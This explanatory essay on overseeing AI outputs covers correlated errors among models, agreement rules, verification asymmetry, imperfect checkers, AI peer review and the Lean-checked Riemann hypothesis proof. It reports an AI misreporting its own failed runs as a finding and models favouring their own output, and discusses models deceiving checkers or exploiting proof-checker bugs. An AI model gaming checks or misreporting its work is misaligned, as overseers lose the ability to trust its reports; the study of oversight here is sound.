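Oracle accuracy also overstates what the models know. On a question with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time, slightly more often than in the real group.

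Chen tested how much the question format matters, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results wrong, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

The table compares the best single model with the oracle on four tests. The first row comes from the Colombian benchmark and the others from Chen.

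| Test | Format | Models | Best model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | Multiple choice | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Open-ended | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | Open-ended | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |

Lucky guesses are much less likely on the two open-ended tests, but the gaps there are still about 10 points, which means that on roughly one question in ten the best model was wrong and some other model was right. An overseer who always uses the best model loses these answers too.

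The lost answers are difficult to recover without a checker. Chen tried four programs that read a question and predict which model will answer it correctly. The most successful closed only 9% of the gap between the best model and the oracle, a gain that could have been due to chance. One of the four, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

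### How often models make the same mistake

The Colombian result is not unusual. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

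Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An overseer who picks models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

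Measuring this properly requires a correction, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

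Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The researchers warn that overseers may rely more on AI judges just as those judges' blind spots become more alike.

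These 2025 studies used older models, but newer measurements show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two responses is better. On one test, the leading models were more accurate than weaker open models but had more errors in common with one another. The average correlation between judges from different leading companies was 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini.

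The problem also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### When more votes make things worse

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, describe the effect of shared mistakes with a quantity they call the truth margin:

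$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1-p).$$

In this formula, p is the voters' average accuracy on a question, and κ (unrelated to the κ of Goel and colleagues) is the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The margin is the correct answer's expected share of the vote minus that of the most popular wrong answer. Adding independent votes makes the correct answer more likely to win if the margin is positive and less likely if it is negative.

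Suppose 40% of the votes are correct. If half of the wrong votes go to the same answer, that answer gets 30% and the correct one wins. If 87% of the wrong votes go to the same answer, as in the Colombian average, that answer gets about 52% and wins. The correct answer would then need about 47% of the vote to win. A lone correct answer among five models has only 20%, so in an equal vote it can at most tie, and only if the other four models all give different answers.

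Sampling the same model again does not change its truth margin. Shen and Yao found that when repeated samples of a model produced a wrong majority, the wrong samples often all gave the same answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the correct answer was still among a model's 16 samples in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong.

Adding different models helps, but only up to a point. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that with independent errors the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. With correlated errors, a group can do better by including a less accurate model that fails on different questions. They also derive a limit for yes-or-no questions. If each model has accuracy α and every pair has the same underlying correlation ρ, the error rate of even an infinitely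 large group cannot fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. Chen measured an average correlation of 0.78 on MATH-500, which would put the limit at about 17%, barely better than one model's 20%. This is only a rough comparison, because MATH-500 does not consist of yes-or-no questions.

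Choosing models that differ from each other modestly improves majority voting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures how differently two models write by compressing their responses together and separately. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct answers than other groups of similar ability.

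Correlated errors make the answers two models agree on less trustworthy, but they do not make an agreement rule lose more correct answers. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and the overseer releases an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent, the rule loses the correct answer on the 32% of questions that exactly one model gets right. About 98% of the released answers are correct.

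Now suppose both models are wrong on 10% of questions instead of 4%, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The share of questions that exactly one model gets right falls to 20%, so the rule loses fewer correct answers. But trust falls to 92%, because more of the released answers are shared mistakes. A low abstention rate may therefore mean only that the models tend to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong.

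### What benchmarks leave out

Most lone answers on benchmarks are probably wrong, so an overseer is usually right to discard them. The Colombian figures allow a rough estimate. The 15 models gave about 1,160 wrong answers. If 13% of those differed from the most popular wrong option, about 150 were less popular errors, many of which only one model would have made. Questions that only one model got wrong add more lone errors. By comparison, there were at most 22 questions that only one model got right.

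Some of those lone correct answers may not reflect greater ability either. At least five questions had exactly one correct response. One had a faulty answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Another asked about a document the models had not received, and a third depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. A model could have got any of these right by guessing.

But benchmarks are poorly suited to finding answers that only one model can produce. A question normally enters a benchmark only if someone already knows the answer, and researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which many models do reasonably well, which is partly why Goel and colleagues chose their two. Such benchmarks contain few problems at the edge of the best model's ability, where an agreement rule loses the most correct answers.

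An agreement rule can lose a much larger share of correct answers on research mathematics than on an ordinary benchmark. On the Colombian benchmark, requiring any two of the 15 models to agree on the right answer would have lost at most 7% of the questions the group could answer. Requiring a second correct proof would have lost two of the seven solved problems in the June round of First Proof and every solution on FrontierMath Erdős. Those samples are too small to predict the loss on other problems. Still, a low loss on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that an agreement rule will lose little on unsolved research problems.

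## Checking an answer that the checker could not have produced

An agreement rule tests an answer by whether other models would give it. Many problems allow a more direct test, because a right answer is far easier to recognise than to find.

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. A person who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, will fail 22 times before finding 83 × 97, but a person who is given those two numbers can check them with one multiplication.

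Verification asymmetry is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. In factoring, the difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored a 250-digit number, a job that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

Much internet encryption relies on factoring large numbers being hard, although nobody has proved that it is. In December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.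 If a model did find a fast way to factor large numbers, an overseer could still check its answers by multiplying the factors, without understanding the method or having a second model that could find them.

### Short certificates

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such question is "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?", for which 83 is a certificate. Another is "Is there a round trip through these 50 cities shorter than 5,000 kilometres?", for which any such route is a certificate.

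More exactly, a type of question is in NP if there is a checking program V and a polynomial q such that, for every question x of that type,

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a } c \text{ with } |c| \le q(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,c) = \text{accept}.$$

Here |x| and |c| are the lengths of the question and the certificate, and V's running time must also grow no faster than a polynomial in |x|. For example, if the time grows with the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time. Trying every possible certificate is much slower, because each extra binary digit in the certificate doubles the number of possibilities. Most computer scientists expect that no method can solve some questions in NP quickly, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP.

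The definition also requires that if the true answer is no, V rejects every certificate. This property, called soundness, holds however capable or malicious the certificate's author is. A sound check therefore works even if none of the models are safe, whereas consensus sampling requires some safe models. Proof checkers for formal mathematics work on the same principle. But soundness guarantees only the property that V tests.

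### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the verifier's law, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His argument relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. When solutions can be checked automatically, the results can be used as scores.

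Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions by quality, not only to accept or reject them.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also says, a benchmark that failed those conditions would have struggled to become popular. There are few well-known tests of tasks that are hard to check, so there is little to compare these results with.

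The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment.

If Wei is right, strong models will pull furthest ahead of the others on tasks with good automatic checks. That would help overseers, who can test a lone answer most easily on those tasks. But training against a flawed check teaches a model to exploit the flaws. If the overseer then uses the same check to decide what to release, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than the check's record on other models' answers would suggest.

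### Where checking gets hard

For some tasks, checking takes as much work as solving. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers requires doing the addition again. Following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing a new one.

Sometimes checking an answer takes longer than producing it. A writer can finish an essay in less time than a fact-checker needs to confirm every statement in it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, another of Wei's examples, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

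Long plans are hard to check because small risks add up. If a plan has 50 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. A reviewer who examined the steps one at a time would find little to object to.

Software is easy to check only where someone has written down what it should do. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works is true only of the visible features. A layperson cannot see how the site stores passwords or how it would cope with ten times as many users. In a blog post on verification, Keles points out that tests cover only the facts a person chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. A program can therefore pass every test and still lack something its users need.

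Claims that something does not exist are harder to check than claims that it does. A checker can confirm that some round trip through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres by measuring one such route. To show that no such route exists, the checker might have to rule out about 3 × 10⁶² routes.

A single argument can sometimes rule out every possibility at once. If someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. But computer scientists doubt that every claim that something doesn't exist has a short proof. "This program has no security holes" is also such a claim. Finding one hole refutes it, but passing any number of ordinary tests doesn't establish it.

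Preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can grade a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading every line of a program. An unsolved problem has no answer key, but an overseer can still write tests before seeing any solution, or require the model to supply evidence that is easier to check than the answer alone.

### Two kinds of error

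Most checkers are imperfect, and an overseer needs to know two things about them. Let t be the share of correct answers that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. If an answer has probability p of being correct before the check, then after a pass the probability is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the earlier jury example, the lone voter had a 30% chance of being right. If the checker passes that voter's answer, the chance rises to 79%, which gives the overseer good reason to side with the lone voter.

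On a hard research problem, perhaps 1% of a model's attempted solutions are correct. An attempt that the same checker passes still has only about an 8% chance of being correct. To bring that chance back to 79%, the checker would have to pass no more than about one in 400 wrong answers.

A strict checker is often the better choice for such problems. If 1% of answers are correct, a checker that passes half of the correct answers and one in a thousand wrong ones would raise the share of correct answers to 83% among those it passes. A model that can produce more candidates can make up for some of the correct answers the checker rejects.

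### Searching until something passes

Producing more candidates also gives the checker more chances to pass a wrong answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On ten of them, each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, and the model can never solve the other 90. The checker passes 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones.

With one attempt per question, the checker passes about one correct answer and one wrong one. If the model instead makes up to 100 attempts at each question and the overseer releases the first that passes, the number of correct answers rises to about nine. But on each of the 90 impossible questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one wrong attempt gets through:

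$$1 - (1-f)^{N} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The overseer therefore releases about 58 wrong answers. The table also shows what happens if every answer must pass two such checkers with independent errors.

| Method | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, one checker | 0.9 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Up to 100 attempts, one checker | 9.1 | 58.0 | 14% |
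| Up to 100 attempts, two independent checkers | 10.0 | 0.9 | 92% |

The checker was no worse in the second row than in the first, but the search gave it many more wrong answers that it could pass, mostly on questions where no correct answer could come up first. A sound check, such as multiplying two factors, has f = 0, so the only downside of searching is the computing time.

The same problem affects checkers that give scores. Suppose the true quality of the candidates and the checker's errors are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. Then, on average, half of the top candidate's lead in score comes from error. That is tolerable, because the other half is real quality. The result is much worse if a few bad candidates can trigger a bug that gives them an extremely high score, because a long enough search will probably find one of these candidates.

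An overseer should also consider how f was estimated. Developers usually estimate it from ordinary mistakes, but a model that is trying to deceive the checker will choose wrong answers that are more likely to pass.

### Combining weak checkers

In the table, a second independent checker made a large difference, but real checkers often share errors, just as models do. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) studied how to combine many unreliable checkers. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 other models evaluated the answers. Some were reward models, which give an answer a numerical score, and others were general language models instructed to act as judges.

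Their generation-verification gap is the difference between oracle accuracy and a selection method's accuracy, measured over 100 answers from one model rather than answers from several models.

Their method, Weaver, turns the scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful checkers and gives the rest different weights. The difficulty is in finding the weights without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver estimates them from how often the checkers agree. If checkers 1 and 2 make independent errors, the share of answers that both approve is

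$$p\,t_1 t_2 + (1-p)\,f_1 f_2.$$

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each checker approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Each then approves 60% of all answers, and both approve 45%. Two checkers that approved 60% of answers at random would both approve only 36%. The extra agreement suggests that the checkers are responding to a real difference between the answers. With enough checkers, Weaver can use these overlaps to estimate how often each one approves correct answers (t) and wrong answers (f), given a rough value for the share of answers that are correct (p) from a small sample of questions with known answers.

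The table gives average results on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Taking a plain average of the scores did worse than choosing the most common answer, while Weaver recovered almost four-fifths of the correct answers that choosing the most common one missed. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the most common answer was right 47% of the time and Weaver's choice was right 72% of the time. An overseer who has good enough checkers and knows which of them to trust can therefore select a correct answer even when it is in the minority.

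Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's judgments. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond, although it was less than a hundredth the size of the model whose answers it graded. This is good evidence that a checker can be much weaker than the model it checks. However, the small model learned from other examples in the same test, so it might do much worse on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

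Weaver's method of estimating weights can also overestimate the accuracy of checkers that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, because they agree more often than chance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding more checkers brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with AIMO 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, because so few of the 100 answers were correct. Overseers are most likely to meet a correct lone answer under these same conditions, when questions are hard and few answers are correct.

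### AI reviewers

Research papers have no answer key, and referees often could not have done the research themselves. A December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested how well AI models can referee papers. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), eight models from different developers reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found.

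If the eight models had overlooked weaknesses independently, each would have had to miss about nine in ten to leave so many undetected. More likely, they tended to miss the same weaknesses. Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

Nine AI systems then decided which papers to accept. When they worked from AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers, compared with 5.8% when they worked from human reviews. An overseer who treated agreement among all nine systems as a strong check would have been overconfident.

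The study measured agreement with human reviewers, who also make mistakes, and gave the models no credit for weaknesses that only the models had noticed. However, Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts. These findings are compatible because a review can be detailed and useful to the author while missing the flaw that makes the main result wrong. That flaw matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the paper.

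When only one model can produce an answer, that model may also be best able to follow it, but models can be biased towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research by Jinming Yang and colleagues on 20 models, which found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

Epoch AI saw the same bias in November 2026, when it repeated its tests on staff work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, and that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a strong model's approval of an answer that only it produced.

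An error from Epoch's October round shows why self-review can fail. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that misses a mistake while writing up its results may well miss it again when reviewing them.

Epoch's human graders did notice, but their work is slow. They scored each output against the standards they use for employees, and the leading models met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it.

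### What a check costs

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google announced in 2025, shows what language models can find when answers are easy to check. The models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs the program and scores the result, and the best programs become the basis for further changes. In one test, AlphaEvolve looked for the smallest regular hexagon that can hold 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1. It found one with sides of length 3.931, and the previous best was 3.943.

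A computer can check such an arrangement by testing whether any of the 55 pairs of small hexagons overlap and whether all 11 fit inside the large one. The test is fast enough for AlphaEvolve to try an enormous number of arrangements, and it doesn't require a second system to find the same one. It must be exact, though, because the improvement was only 0.012, and an evaluator that ignored small overlaps could have reported a gain of that size where there was none.

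Checking costs more when each candidate needs an experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a new way of training models and were scored on how much their method improved a model's performance. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' best methods achieved at most 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to rely on the measured gain instead of the agent's own account.

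In biology, checking a design may require making it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). The laboratory could discard the designs that failed and keep the rest, but a success rate of 11% would be useless to someone who could not run the test. Even a protein that attaches to its target may not be safe or effective as a medicine.

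A laboratory check can also be wrong. In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported in a paper that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory under AI control, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. To determine whether each attempt had succeeded, its software compared the X-ray pattern of the resulting powder with a predicted pattern. No outside group had confirmed the materials when the paper appeared.

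In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. The predictions assumed that different metal atoms would occupy separate, regular positions in a crystal. Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the atoms were probably mixed at random over the same positions, which would make the product an already known material. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so the software passed many of these products.

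The Berkeley team defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do, but the A-Lab's check had a systematic flaw that running the same software again would not have exposed. The critics found the flaw by applying different expertise to the same measurements, without having to repeat the syntheses.

### Trusting a record

Sometimes an answer can be checked only after it has to be used. A forecaster must issue a hurricane warning before seeing where the storm goes. But forecasters soon learn which forecasts were right, and a season of results gives them a record they can use when the next storm forms.

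Google DeepMind's hurricane model has such a record. It was the best of 11 models in the 2025 season and beat the official US forecast, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that the model's three-day forecasts were, on average, as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the forecasts up to early September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). His figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% five days ahead. It also beat every other publicly available model in the comparison, which left out the European Centre's models.

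The methods that DeepMind's model beat include the HCCA consensus. This consensus combines the best-performing models and continually corrects for their known biases, so it is much better than an equal vote. A rule that accepted DeepMind's track forecasts only when they matched the consensus would have discarded forecasts that were, on average, more accurate than the consensus.

The HCCA consensus was the most accurate method for predicting how strong storms would become, while DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts. The record therefore supports trusting the single model on a storm's path and the consensus on its strength.

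Average error also doesn't measure how consistent a forecast is from one run to the next, which matters to people who have to order an evacuation. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its predictions jumped around between runs. The official forecast shifted gradually, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center give up some accuracy for consistency because officials find it hard to act on a forecast that changes every six hours.

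An overseer deciding whether to trust a lone forecast should look at the model's past disagreements with the group. A model can have an excellent overall record because it usually agrees with everyone else. Suppose it was closer to the truth in 60 of 100 independent disagreements. A model with no advantage would do that well less than 3% of the time. Six out of ten would be weak evidence, since a model with no advantage would do at least that well 38% of the time. Forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors, so even a busy hurricane season provides fewer independent cases than forecasts.

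A track record takes far longer to build with drugs. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to discover drugs, announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that regulators usually require before approving a drug. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

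Even then, the result would count as only one success for the system that found the drug, while many of a hurricane model's forecasts can be checked in a single season. An overseer could wait decades for enough finished trials to judge a drug-discovery system by its record. In the meantime, researchers have to decide whether to trust each candidate separately, using laboratory and animal tests and then small human trials, before anyone pays for a large one.

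## AI proofs that no other model had found

A computer can test every step of a mathematical proof written in Lean, which can cut the time needed to check it from years to hours. In November 2026, this let mathematicians accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that only one AI had found and nobody could explain from beginning to end.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. One can estimate the number of primes up to n by treating each whole number x as having a 1/ln x chance of being prime. When n is a million, this gives about 78,627 primes, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 here.

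On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. The archive had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had run past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

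No other AI was known to have a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written a rival paper, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called it "not-ready-for-prime-time" in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Under a rule requiring a second model to produce the proof, the first model's proof would therefore have been withheld. Instead, the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, spent a day checking it. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" on 21 November that the proof was correct.

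### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) traces Lean to 2013, when Leo de Moura developed it at Microsoft. Lean's library, Mathlib, now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. The statement is code that defines a claim, and it can be valid code even if the claim is false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

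$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3,\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile the statement, but it should never accept a proof of it.

An AI can find a proof by any method, including guesswork. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If the kernel works properly, an overseer does not have to trust the AI or the much larger software that helped to write the proof.

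Until recently, few new results could have met a requirement for a formal proof. Hales spent years proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and formalising the proof took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Four questions about the Riemann proof

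Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published four questions to ask before trusting a theorem that an AI has proved in Lean. The communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis.

Buzzard starts with whether the Lean statement matches the claim in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which encodes the primes:

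$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s \ne 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

In words, every zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the function has no finite value. Because the definition already existed, Claude could not choose an easier statement that only looked like the right one.

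The next question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that all 175,187 files compiled (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of other people soon reported the same result. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores. He also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because compiling unknown Lean code could in theory delete his files.

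Code that compiles may still prove the wrong statement. A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" would not prove the Riemann hypothesis if its author had redefined the zeta function. Volunteers therefore wrote the correct statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland also checked that the archive's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

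The last question is whether the proof itself is valid. Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" or add an assumption as a new axiom, so a careless reader could mistake an incomplete proof for a complete one. Sutherland found that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several programs then checked the steps:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
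| nanoda, written independently in the language Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a formally verified checker | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

nanoda and con-leche worked on an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file containing only data. Malicious code in the original archive therefore could not interfere with them.

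Some checks were still unfinished when the communities made their announcement. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel was still checking the exported copy, and that Buzzard had been waiting for a full run of Comparator, one of the programs that match proofs to statements. Three days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a full Comparator run on its 76,000-line edition took five hours, and that all six kernels in the run accepted the proof.

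### Agreement among checkers

The Riemann case involved a kind of agreement rule, in which several independent programs had to accept the proof but did not have to find it themselves.

Requiring several checkers to accept a proof is much less demanding than requiring a second model to write it. Every correctly working checker should accept every valid proof, so adding checkers takes computing time but should lose few correct answers. By contrast, each model added to the juries that judged SQL queries also rejected some correct queries.

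A checker can fail to accept a valid proof. The versions of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, bundled with a recent release of Lean stopped because they did not support one kind of definition in the Riemann proof. The bundled version of lean4lean could not read files from the older release Alpöge had used. A program that counted these failures as rejections would have withheld the proof. But Sutherland could see from the error messages that none of the checkers had found a bad step, and other versions of con-leche and lean4lean accepted the proof.

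When a checker stops, someone can usually find out exactly where and why. A weaker model's failure to find a proof is much harder to interpret.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved.

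In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, explains how AI made bugs in proof checkers a more pressing problem. For many years, people found very few serious bugs in Lean. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people also worried that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof.

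Breitner has not seen an agent try to get a false proof past a proof checker's kernel unless someone asked it to. Aaronson saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof, but he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could do it, and that developers should urgently fix the remaining problems. An honest mistake is very unlikely to hit a kernel bug, whereas a model trying to get a false proof accepted would look for one.

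Running several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, makes such an attack harder because the same false proof has to pass all of them. The Lean community now maintains a public collection of 36 checkers. But checkers can have correlated errors, as models can. They all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect every one, and several programmers might misunderstand the same complicated rule.

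Hales addresses the logic behind Lean, which is based on type theory. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Most mathematicians are more used to set theory, which avoids the same paradoxes in another way. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses. Werner also translated one version of that type theory back into set theory, with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would surprise most mathematicians. This is good reason to trust the logic, but it doesn't show whether a programmer has implemented it correctly.

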